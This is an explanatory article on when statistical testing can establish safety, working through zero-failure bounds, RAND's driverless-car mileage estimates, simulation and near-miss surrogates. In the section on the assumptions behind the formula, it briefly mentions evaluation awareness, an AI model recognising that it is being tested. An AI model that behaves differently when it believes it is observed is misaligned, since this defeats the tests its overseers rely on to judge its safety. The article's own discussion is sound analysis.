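# When statistical testing is enough to show safety: driverless cars, aviation and AI alignment

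## What can a test tell you about how often a system fails?

Statistical testing means running a system on cases drawn from the conditions of its use and counting the failures to estimate how often it will fail. The other main source of trust in a machine is assurance, which is evidence from how people designed, built, analysed and reviewed it. Most safety-critical industries use both, in very different proportions. The case for driverless cars rests heavily on statistical testing, which can require hundreds of millions of test miles, while civil aviation relies on assurance for its software and sets no numerical failure target for it.

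*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) distinguishes a "statistical" position from a "perfectionist" one. People who take the statistical position want a failure rate, inferred from running the system under realistic conditions. Perfectionists want convincing evidence that the program contains no defects, and look for it in careful development, inspections and mathematical proof. But rigorously checked programs still turn out to contain bugs, and a proof covers a formal description of the program, which may differ from the system in use. People who rely on statistical testing have to trust that the test conditions match the conditions of use, which is hard to judge.

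Developers of AI models face the same choice of evidence. They would most like to show that a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it.

### Failure rates and the conditions of use

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per mile, per hour or per use, depending on what the system does. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) contrasts flight control, which runs continuously and so has a rate per hour, with a nuclear reactor's protection system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For the protection system, the useful figure is the chance that it fails when called upon.

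A program that fails on a particular input will generally fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. Littlewood explains that software still has a failure rate because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will turn up. The rate therefore depends on the operational profile, the mix and frequency of situations that the system meets in real use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". A new profile can change the failure rate without any change to the code. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

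A failure rate is average-case evidence because it measures how often a system fails on typical inputs. Worst-case evidence would show that the system does not fail on any input in a stated class, however unusual. Similarly, Bertolino and Strigini call a program correct if it executes properly on every possible demand. They think a claim of correctness is plausible in a few situations, such as when a very simple program compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or when the claim covers one narrow kind of failure and a formal proof excludes it. They call the chance of perfection negligible for large telephone switching programs or word processors. Sampling can provide worst-case evidence only if the testers can run every input in the class.

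### The zero-failure bound

Even if a system has no failures in a test, its failure rate may be above zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate still compatible with that result.

Suppose that failures arrive independently of one another at a constant rate r per hour. The chance of getting through one hour without a failure is then e^(-r), which for small r is almost exactly 1 − r. Independence means that the chances for successive hours multiply, so the chance of getting through n hours is

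e^(-r) × e^(-r) × … = e^(-rn).

The higher the rate, the less likely the clean record. Now look for the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(-rn) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rn = 2.996, or

r ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. Statisticians call this zero-failure bound the rule of three. It also works when n counts separate trials instead of hours. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients with no complications. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to proofreading: 20 pages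 without a typo support the claim that fewer than 15% of pages have one, and 200 such pages lower the bound to 1.5%. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of testing but never reaches zero.

If a machine has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the bound is 3/1,000, so the strongest claim the record supports is that the machine fails at most about 3 times per 1,000 hours. This doesn't show that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours, because a machine that fails once per 1,000 hours on average would still have a 37% chance of running that long without a failure. To support a claim of one failure per 1,000 hours, the testers would need 3,000 hours without a failure.

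The 95% is the test's confidence level, which means a system whose true failure rate was at or above the bound would have produced the clean record at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system meets the bound is a different quantity, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. A 1,000-hour test has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure in a machine that averages 3 failures per 1,000 hours, but only about a 10% chance if the machine averages one failure per 10,000 hours.

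Higher confidence requires more testing. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the multiplier as 4.6 for 99% confidence, compared with 3 for 95%. To show at 99% confidence that a reactor protection system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, they need about 46,000. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a test of the larger size for the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. A simulator can run that many demands, but no one has the 4.6 billion failure-free hours needed to show, at the same confidence, a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours.

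Whether a given bound is good enough depends on how much the system will be used. The same formula gives the chance that the system never fails over that use. Bertolino and Strigini imagine a protection system that a plant calls on twice a year for 30 years, or 60 times in all. If its chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 per demand, it has a 94% chance of never failing. If a car model sells a million and each car makes 300 trips a year for ten years, a critical component in that model has to work on 3 billion trips. Even at one failure per billion trips, the chance that it never fails in any of those cars is 5%.

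Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. An observer who begins with no information and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give the system a 50:50 chance of lasting another 1,000. By their formula, the chance of lasting another 10,000 is about 9%. They also found that to believe, after 1,000 hours of testing, that the system will more likely than not last a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins. To be justified, that prior belief has to come from assurance.

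### Five assumptions behind the formula

The calculation is short because it assumes a lot. Ladkin and Littlewood report that some developers "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and conclude that their software is good enough. They say this reasoning usually fails because the conditions for the formula do not hold.

To show how often a system will fail in use, tests must resemble the conditions of that use. A boiler's perfect record from May to September is little evidence of how it will run in January. The mismatch can be less obvious with software. Some critical programs have a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which they stop doing their normal job. The operating history that a buyer receives will usually contain no such episodes, so the buyer has no warning that the program will fail if their own plant sometimes produces those inputs. In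 another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

From the maintenance-mode case they conclude that the inputs in testing and in use must have the same distribution, "Not merely similar; but identical." As a practical rule this looks too strict, because the error a mismatch can cause is limited. If the tests omit a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 uses, and the system always fails in it, this adds 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate. Someone claiming 3 failures in 1,000 uses can ignore that addition, but it would invalidate a claim of one in a billion. The demand for an exact match therefore becomes serious when the claimed failure rate is very low.

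Failures must also be independent. Pressing the button on a smoke alarm a hundred times in one afternoon is much closer to one test than to a hundred, because every press uses the same battery and sensor. Software runs are often linked through memory. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that Linux deliberately leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers, so each run carries something over from the one before. The formula is better suited to a protection system that returns to the same starting state after every use. Bertolino and Strigini add that software failures tend to cluster over short periods, but that whole missions, such as separate flights, can usually be treated as independent.

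Estimating a failure rate from a test assumes that the system does not change. If a cyclist rides for years without a brake failure and then fits a new cable, the record applies only to the old brakes. Developers often break this assumption because the natural response to a failure in testing is to repair the fault. Littlewood objects to counting the hours before the repair because a bad repair can make the program less reliable by any amount, and those hours give no information about the repair. His conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only from the last change.

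Some statistical models use the whole history of failures and repairs, and they can give accurate predictions at modest levels of reliability, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. That improvement of less than four times took nearly twelve times as much running. Testing removes the faults that show up often first, leaving the rare ones. In a set of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have appeared roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

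Testers must recognise a failure when it happens. If a freezer thaws and refreezes while its owners are on holiday, they will find solid food when they return and won't know it failed. Ladkin and Littlewood require testers to detect every failure, including any that another fault hides, and to raise no false alarms. If testers notice only one failure in ten, the bound they calculate applies only to the failures they can notice, and the true rate may be ten times higher.

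Finally, the system must not behave differently because someone is testing it. Ladkin and Littlewood do not list this condition separately, and for most machinery there is no need to. A shut-down system that receives the same sensor readings in a rehearsal as in an emergency cannot tell the two apart. In principle this condition is part of the first assumption, since the tester's presence is a circumstance that every test contains and ordinary use lacks. It is worth listing separately because no amount of further testing of the same kind helps. With AI models it has become a practical concern called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

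### Rejecting a claim and accepting one

Refuting a claim of safety takes far less evidence than supporting it. For example, it takes 3 million hours without a failure to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that a system fails at most once in a million hours. But if that claim were true, the chance of a failure in the first 1,000 hours would be at most about 1 in 1,000, so a single failure in that time would make the claim very hard to believe.

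The one failure is decisive here because the test was so short compared with the claimed interval. When the two are of similar length, failures are more ambiguous. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, describes a test plan for a system required to average 100 hours between failures. The testers run it for 300 hours and accept it, at 80% confidence, if it fails no more than once. If it fails twice or more, they conclude that it does not exceed the requirement. But two failures in 300 hours is an average of one per 150 hours, which is better than required, so this result leaves the claim unproven without refuting it. A system that truly averaged 200 hours between failures would fail this test about 44% of the time.

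The asymmetry makes even a little realistic testing worthwhile for systems whose required reliability no test could confirm. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system went into service with a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission and that one realistic test would have exposed. The Space Shuttle's software, when first delivered, had a fault that upset its synchronisation in more than 1 start-up in 100. Even at 1 in 100, a very high rate for a spacecraft, a tester would need about 300 realistic start-ups for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

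## How many test miles would show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver?

Few people die per mile of human driving, so it is hard to show in a test that a driverless car is safer. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in about 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is one death every 92 million miles, a distance that would take someone who drives 10,000 miles a year about 9,000 years.

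The first estimates of the test mileage were short calculations using the zero-failure bound. By 2012, Google's self-driving cars had reportedly covered about 200,000 miles with occasional help from safety drivers, and 1,000 miles without any. Smith (2012), in *Driving at Perfection*, calculated that they would need 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99% confidence, that they crashed less often than ordinary cars, and 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show the same for fatal crashes. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, did the same calculation for heavy trucks, which have professional drivers and cover much of their distance on relatively safe freeways. A driverless truck would need 2.6 million miles without a crash, or 241 million without a fatal one.

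All four figures are about 4.6 times the average distance between events, because 4.6 is the multiplier for 99% confidence. They are minimums because they apply only if the driverless vehicle has no crashes of the relevant kind during the test.

### The RAND calculations

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, also calculates the test mileage needed for a car that sometimes kills people. It covers three questions, each of which takes a different amount of driving to answer.

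They began with the car that kills nobody. At 95% confidence the zero-failure bound is 3/n, so the number of miles needed to bring it down to the human rate is

n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

This is close to Smith's 300 million despite the lower confidence level, because the benchmarks differ. Smith counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes, one per 65 million miles, so a fatal collision between two cars counted twice. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, one per 92 million miles. Their figure would be about 420 million at 99% confidence and 64 million at 50%, the level the car industry sometimes accepts for components.

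Next, they asked how many miles it would take to measure the car's death rate to within 20%. Suppose the test ends with x deaths. If deaths occur independently, the count has a standard deviation of about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side of the count. This margin is 20% of the count when 1.96/√x = 0.2, which gives x ≈ 96. A car with the same death rate as human drivers would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths.

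Finally, they asked how many miles it would take to show that a car is better than a human driver if it is 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. Chance could produce a gap of that size, so the test has to allow for it. At 95% confidence, the car passes if x + 1.645√x is below the human total, where x is the car's death count. The multiplier is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because the test is only for a difference in one direction. With 43 deaths the car only just passes. But 43 is its average result, so it would do worse about half the time and fail despite being safer. The test's statistical power is therefore only 50%.

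To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock added a second margin, 0.842 standard deviations, to cover the car's bad luck. With H for the human rate and r for the car's rate, the formula is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − r))² ≈ 11.3 billion miles.

At that distance the expected totals are 124 deaths for human drivers and 99 for the car.

The study's answer to this last question is 5 billion miles for 50% power and 11 billion for 80%, and people quote both. Both figures appear in Kalra and Paddock's original RAND report and in the journal version from later in 2016. The larger one is the better guide for planning a test, since few companies would pay for a test that a safer car fails half the time. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article, gives 500 billion, but this must be a misprint for 5 billion because the article pairs it with 225 years of driving,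 the same time the study gives for 5 billion miles.

The estimates in years are for a fleet of 100 cars, more than any known test fleet had at the time, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 12.5 years, 8.8 billion take 400, and 11.3 billion take 518, which the study's summary table rounds to 500.

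### Counting injuries and crashes instead

The mileage falls steeply when testers count more common events. Police reports for 2013 give 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock ran the same three calculations for each, with the time for 100 cars in brackets:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
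| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Car is better, if it is 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is of little use for crashes, because no car in traffic can avoid them all. Even a driverless car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind. By the end of 2015, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and been involved in 11 crashes. Seven were too minor to require a report to the state, two involved an injury and none was fatal.

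Even so, a crash comparison can be practical. Human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes in 10 million miles, so a test of that length would have around a 75% chance of showing that a car with half their crash rate is better. Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* quotes Paddock as telling reporters that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is true for deaths, and for crashes if the car is only slightly better than a human.

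Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, thought crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal and driverless cars will still have them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, posted to an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) read from RAND's graph that about a million crash-free miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and with the same frequency. A fleet that tests mostly on quiet, dry roads would not meet this requirement, known as a matching operational profile.

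Bishop's argument also holds only if driverless crashes are fatal about as often as crashes by human drivers. A car that avoided most minor crashes but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while driving fast could crash less often than human drivers do and still have a higher death rate.

### The size of the improvement

The billions of miles in the death column come from assuming that the car is only a little better than a human. Kalra and Paddock's formula divides by the square of the gap between the car's rate and the human rate, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles. For a car that is 5% better, they calculate 215 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

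A much safer car needs far fewer miles. Suppose the car is really 80% safer than a human driver. In 580 million miles, drivers at the human rate would cause 6.3 deaths on average. Deaths that occur independently at a constant rate follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count. With an average of 6.3, the chance of seeing two deaths or fewer is

e^(-6.3) × (1 + 6.3 + 6.3²/2) ≈ 0.05.

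If the fleet finishes 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers would cause 1.3 deaths on average over that distance and would pass this test about 87% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock's formula does not work for this case. It gives about 180 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a car that never kills anyone would need 275 million. The formula approximates the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, which they say works when more than 30 events are expected. But the safer car would cause an average of 0.4 deaths in 180 million miles. The table below compares the formula with an exact Poisson test at 95% confidence and at least 80% power.

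| How much safer the car really is | Miles by the formula | Miles by the exact test | Time for 100 cars, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 222 billion | 10,000 years |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 590 years |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 81 years |
| 80% | 180 million | 580 million | 26 years |

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, blamed the bell curve for the very large estimates that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, had published. Using an exact method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes, Young found that the miles required would usually be "only in the millions", not billions. The bell curve does fit such small counts poorly, but it isn't why RAND's figure is so large. In the 20% case, the exact test needs slightly more miles than the bell-curve formula. Young's figures are lower because they are for a car with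 almost no fatal crashes, close to the "Vision Zero" aim of eliminating road deaths. Even so, the United States would require hundreds of millions of miles. For Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, Young's own answer was 1.9 billion.

The test mileage is hard to plan because it depends on how much safer the car is, which is what the test is meant to find out. A company that expects its car to be 80% safer might plan a test of 580 million miles. If the car is only 20% safer, that test will probably be inconclusive, and the company will learn only that the improvement is smaller than it hoped.

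### Asking for more than "better than a human"

Showing that a car is safer than a human driver by a specified margin takes more miles than showing that it is safer at all, however safe the car is. To show that it is at least 80% safer, testers would need about 1.4 billion miles even if the car killed nobody.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a much stricter target, a death rate 1,000 times lower than that of human drivers. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and they doubted that society would accept machines that kill people as often as human drivers do. They chose the target partly by analogy with airbags and aircraft. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. The target is therefore one death per 30 billion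 miles, which they took as the distance that would have to be driven.

That distance is too short for the usual standard of proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves prove that a test as long as the average interval between accidents cannot reliably distinguish a car that has accidents from one that never does. Reaching 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles, or 275 billion with RAND's benchmark, which is about a third of theirs.

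They also point out that changing a single line of the planning software would mean restarting the whole test. Littlewood gives the same advice for any repaired program. Restarting a 30-billion-mile test is plainly infeasible. It is less clear that every change should invalidate the earlier test miles of a car that only has to be safer than a human driver. That depends on how much confidence the developer can get from checking the change in other ways.

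There is no agreed figure for how much safer than humans a machine should be. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, assumed a factor of 10 to 100 and acknowledged that they had no deeper justification for it. They noted that even if driverless cars were 100 times safer, they would kill about 30 people a year in Germany, where lightning kills about four. They agreed with Kalra and Paddock that direct statistical proof is largely infeasible, which is true for a target that strict.

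### Which human drivers?

A car also needs more test miles if the human drivers it is compared with are safer. Gottschalk and colleagues give Germany's 2019 rate as 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres on all roads and 1.1 on motorways. A car compared with the average German driver would need about 470 million miles without a death. A car that drives only on motorways should be compared with people driving there, and would need 1.7 billion.

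Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all American traffic, including motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving motorcyclists out would lower the benchmark and raise the number of test miles needed. Kalra and Paddock included them because driverless vehicles might one day replace all kinds of travel, including some motorcycling.

The benchmark also changes over time. Deaths on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline to better vehicle design. A developer would have needed 173 million test miles without a death to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers in 1994, and 275 million to show the same for 2013.

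The human figures for injuries and crashes are also incomplete, because people do not report every accident. To allow for this, Kalra and Paddock give higher estimates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A company that compares every bump its cars suffer with only police-reported human crashes will make its cars look worse than they are. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly to get the lowest possible mileage, and they note that a test that allowed for uncertainty in the rate would need more miles.

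### Before release and after it

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they put cars on the market. They recommended other evidence, including simulation, mathematical modelling and tests of particular scenarios, but warned that even these might not settle whether the cars are safe. They wanted regulators to run pilot studies and revise the rules as evidence came in.

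They did not conclude that driverless cars are dangerous or that regulators should keep them off the road. Kalra later studied the effects of delay with David Groves, and they found that introducing the cars when they are just better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. But the earlier result implies that "just better" takes the most miles to establish, so a regulator who followed this advice would have to act on weaker evidence than 95% confidence, at least for deaths.

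Testing a weaker claim can take fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which checks only that a car is no more than some small amount worse than a human driver. If regulators would tolerate a car up to 20% worse, and the car is actually 20% better, the gap the test has to detect doubles and the required mileage drops to a quarter, about 2.8 billion miles.

The other way is to keep collecting data after release. The 500-year estimate is based on a fleet of 100 cars, while Americans drive 11 billion miles in less than a day and a half. A service with 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 500 million miles annually. If its cars were 80% safer than human drivers, it could expect to show this in about 14 months, but showing a 20% improvement would take 26 years. Commercial fleets have since begun to collect this data.

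Data from cars in public use can also expose a bad car fairly quickly. If a fleet were ten times deadlier than human drivers, it would cause about three deaths in 27 million miles, where human drivers would cause 0.3. Two deaths would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet was worse, and it would have an 80% chance of causing at least two in that distance. But this evidence would come only after people had died, and until then the public would be sharing the road with cars that nobody had shown to be safe. Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers, insurers, government and consumers should share the liability during pilot studies.

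## Can simulation and near-misses replace most of those miles?

A developer can greatly reduce the test miles needed by using other evidence. Near-misses happen far more often than crashes, and a simulator can make dangerous traffic as common as the developer likes. The developer can also put the car through a set of dangerous scenes and compare its results with those of a model of a human driver who never looks away. Evidence about the car's design can give some confidence before the first test mile. Some of these methods can cut the mileage by a factor of thousands, but each relies on an assumption that driving the full distance would have tested.

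### Near-misses

A surrogate event is a more frequent event that testers count in place of a rare one. The link between the two is a simple product:

crashes per mile = near-misses per mile × share of near-misses that end in a crash.

A short test can measure near-misses, but if it contains no crashes, it can't directly measure the share of near-misses that become crashes. Researchers extrapolate that share from how close each encounter came, measured for example by the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

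Suppose that in a million miles a fleet has 1,000 encounters with a gap under 1 second, 100 under 0.75 seconds and 10 under 0.5 seconds. Each quarter-second reduction in the gap cuts the number by a factor of ten. If the pattern continues, we would expect one encounter under 0.25 seconds and 0.1 at zero, where the vehicles touch. That is an estimate of one crash per 10 million miles from a test of one million. Under the zero-failure bound, supporting the same claim would take 30 million miles without a crash.

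The estimate depends on the pattern continuing below half a second, where the fleet has almost no data. This is plausible for human drivers, because their errors are mostly misjudged distances and late reactions, which range continuously from small to large. Software can fail differently, keeping a generous gap from every obstacle it detects but not braking at all for one it misses. If the software in this example also fails to recognise overturned lorries, and hits one every 2 million miles, those crashes won't be preceded by near-misses, and the true crash rate will be six times the estimate. Improving how the software handles ordinary encounters would lower the estimate but wouldn't prevent these crashes.

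The best-known surrogate for crashes in testing driverless cars is the disengagement, when a human safety driver takes over from the software. According to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the best cars in California's 2021 reports had about one disengagement per 50,000 miles, about ten times the rate at which human drivers crash. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a safety driver may take over for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company can lower its number by testing on empty roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that the relation between "almost an accident" and an accident holds in difficult, rare cases.

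Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of disengagements at Waymo. They fitted models that forecast the next disengagements from the trend so far, and corrected each model for its past errors. The forecasts were useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a falling rate may not mean the cars are getting safer. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more, watch it less and fail to take over when they should. A company judged by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce them even in ways that don't make its cars safer.

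### Making dangerous traffic common

A simulator can cover any number of miles, but if it copies ordinary traffic, nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulation, then corrects the results for their increased frequency.

Let x stand for everything the other road users do during one simulated drive, and P(x) for how likely that is in real traffic. The tester draws drives from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous behaviour is more common, and gives each one a weight of P(x)/q(x). After n drives, the estimated chance of a crash is

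(1/n) × Σ [1 if drive i ends in a crash, otherwise 0] × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and that the driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million trips. To measure this to within 20%, testers need about 96 crashes, which would take 96 million ordinary trips. If the simulator produces the cut-in on every second trip, they need only 19,200 simulated trips. Each crash is weighted by the real cut-in rate divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 96 × 0.0002 / 19,200, or one per million trips.

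The method needs the right value of P. If dangerous cut-ins really happen on 1 trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. It also needs q to be above zero for every possible drive that could end in a crash. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry on 1 trip in 100,000 and the car crashes in half of those cases. This adds five crashes per million trips. If the simulator contains no mattresses, the estimate stays at one per million when the true rate is six, and running the simulator for longer makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

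A good q is hard to find by hand, because every nearby vehicle can do something different at every moment. Feng and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, trained a neural network to find one. The simulated vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, with a probability it has learned. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward, and the reward was higher the less the crash estimate varied. Nearly all moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash and are useless for training, so the researchers removed them from the training data, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In their basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, they dropped 99.78% of the time steps.

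They then counted how many drives it took to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%. Ordinary simulation took 190 million and theirs took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was about 940-fold for 25-kilometre trips and about 2,400-fold for a model of a busy German roundabout. They also put a real car, running open-source driving software, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimate settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary traffic.

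To check the correction, they compared 3.15 million accelerated drives with 234 million ordinary simulated ones. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated drives, but after weighting, the crash rates, types of crash and impact speeds matched. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works. The check is weaker for unusual crashes, since the ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes in total.

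Both sides of that comparison come from the same simulator, so the comparison can't show that the simulator resembles a real road. The simulated highway car crashed about once in 1.6 million miles, which would make it three times as safe as the average driver. But in the simulation it could not skid on ice or misread temporary signs. Feng and colleagues describe six layers of a driving scene and say their study mainly covers two, moving objects and the shape of the road. They think large-scale driving data could supply the others, which include weather, road furniture and temporary changes.

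More recent work makes it easier to put equipment faults into such tests. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released software that corrupts data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) in 94 ways, at four levels of severity. They found that public datasets of bad driving conditions mostly cover weather and leave out most faults in hardware, calibration and software. Testers can use the software to see whether a car copes with a given fault, but to estimate a crash rate from the results, they also need to know how often each fault happens on the road.

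### Situations nobody has listed

The usual objection to simulation is that every simulator leaves out rare situations nobody has thought of. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further and argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose a simulator predicts one car's crash rate perfectly. The developer then changes the software, and once in 100 million times the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to that behaviour, because the old version never did it. Recorded traffic has the same gap, since it mostly shows people reacting to other people.

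One reply is that nobody has to list whole situations, because a simulator can combine familiar elements in new ways. Feng and colleagues' method produced an unscripted crash in which one vehicle cut in ahead of the test car, another moved across from behind on the left and a third accelerated from behind on the right, boxing it in. But a simulator that only combines cars can't produce a situation with a mattress in it.

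Another reply is to use road miles to estimate how much the simulator is missing. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles and every dangerous situation it meets is already in the simulator. By the zero-failure bound, dangers missing from the simulator turn up less than once per 6.7 million miles. Showing this takes far less driving than counting deaths. But human drivers have one death per 92 million miles, so if 1 in 14 of the missing dangers killed someone, they alone could make the car as deadly as a human driver. The developer would still need another reason to believe that the car copes with surprises, for example by slowing down when it doesn't understand a scene.

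It is also hard to know which situations are dangerous for a machine. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that some fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems began in scenes that a person would consider safe. In accelerated testing, the simulated traffic behaves normally in scenes that the method rates as safe, so a crash there is as rare as in ordinary traffic, and 156 tests would almost certainly miss it.

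### Comparison with an attentive driver

A scenario test puts the car into a dangerous scene, in simulation or on a track, and records whether it crashes. Every test is informative because every scene is dangerous. Developers can take the scenes from real crashes and have the driverless software replace one of the drivers. They then run the same scenes with a model of a human driver who is sober, always watching the road and able to brake or steer after a realistic delay.

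The attentive driver is a demanding standard, since real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But the comparison only shows how the car does once it is in a dangerous scene, and the crash rate also depends on how often it gets into one. A set of human crashes also leaves out scenes that people handle easily but software might not, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road.

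If testers draw 300 scenes at random from a large collection and a car passes them all, they can say with 95% confidence that it would fail fewer than 1% of the whole collection. They can't say this if the developer has already tuned the software on those scenes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this overfitting, and they consider passing the listed scenarios weak evidence that a car would pass similar ones, even when developers take care. Testers would also need evidence that the collection represents real driving.

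### Proving the rules and testing the sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed to take driving decisions out of statistical testing altogether. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/2b − v₂²/2B.

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ that of the car ahead, and t the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the car ahead brakes at B. With both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, t = 0.5 seconds, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 79 metres. If B is 10 instead, the distance is 90 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set such values.

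Similar rules cover lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. When a situation becomes dangerous, the car must respond in a prescribed way, such as by braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can happen if every road user obeys the rules, and that a car that obeys them never causes a collision. A developer can check a change to the planning software against the rules instead of restarting the road test.

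The proof only covers who is to blame for a crash, so it doesn't give a death rate. A car with others on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light and the car is already too close to stop, the car isn't to blame under the rules. A car could therefore obey every rule and still kill people more often than a skilled driver who anticipates other people's mistakes. The proof also assumes that other drivers brake no harder than B.

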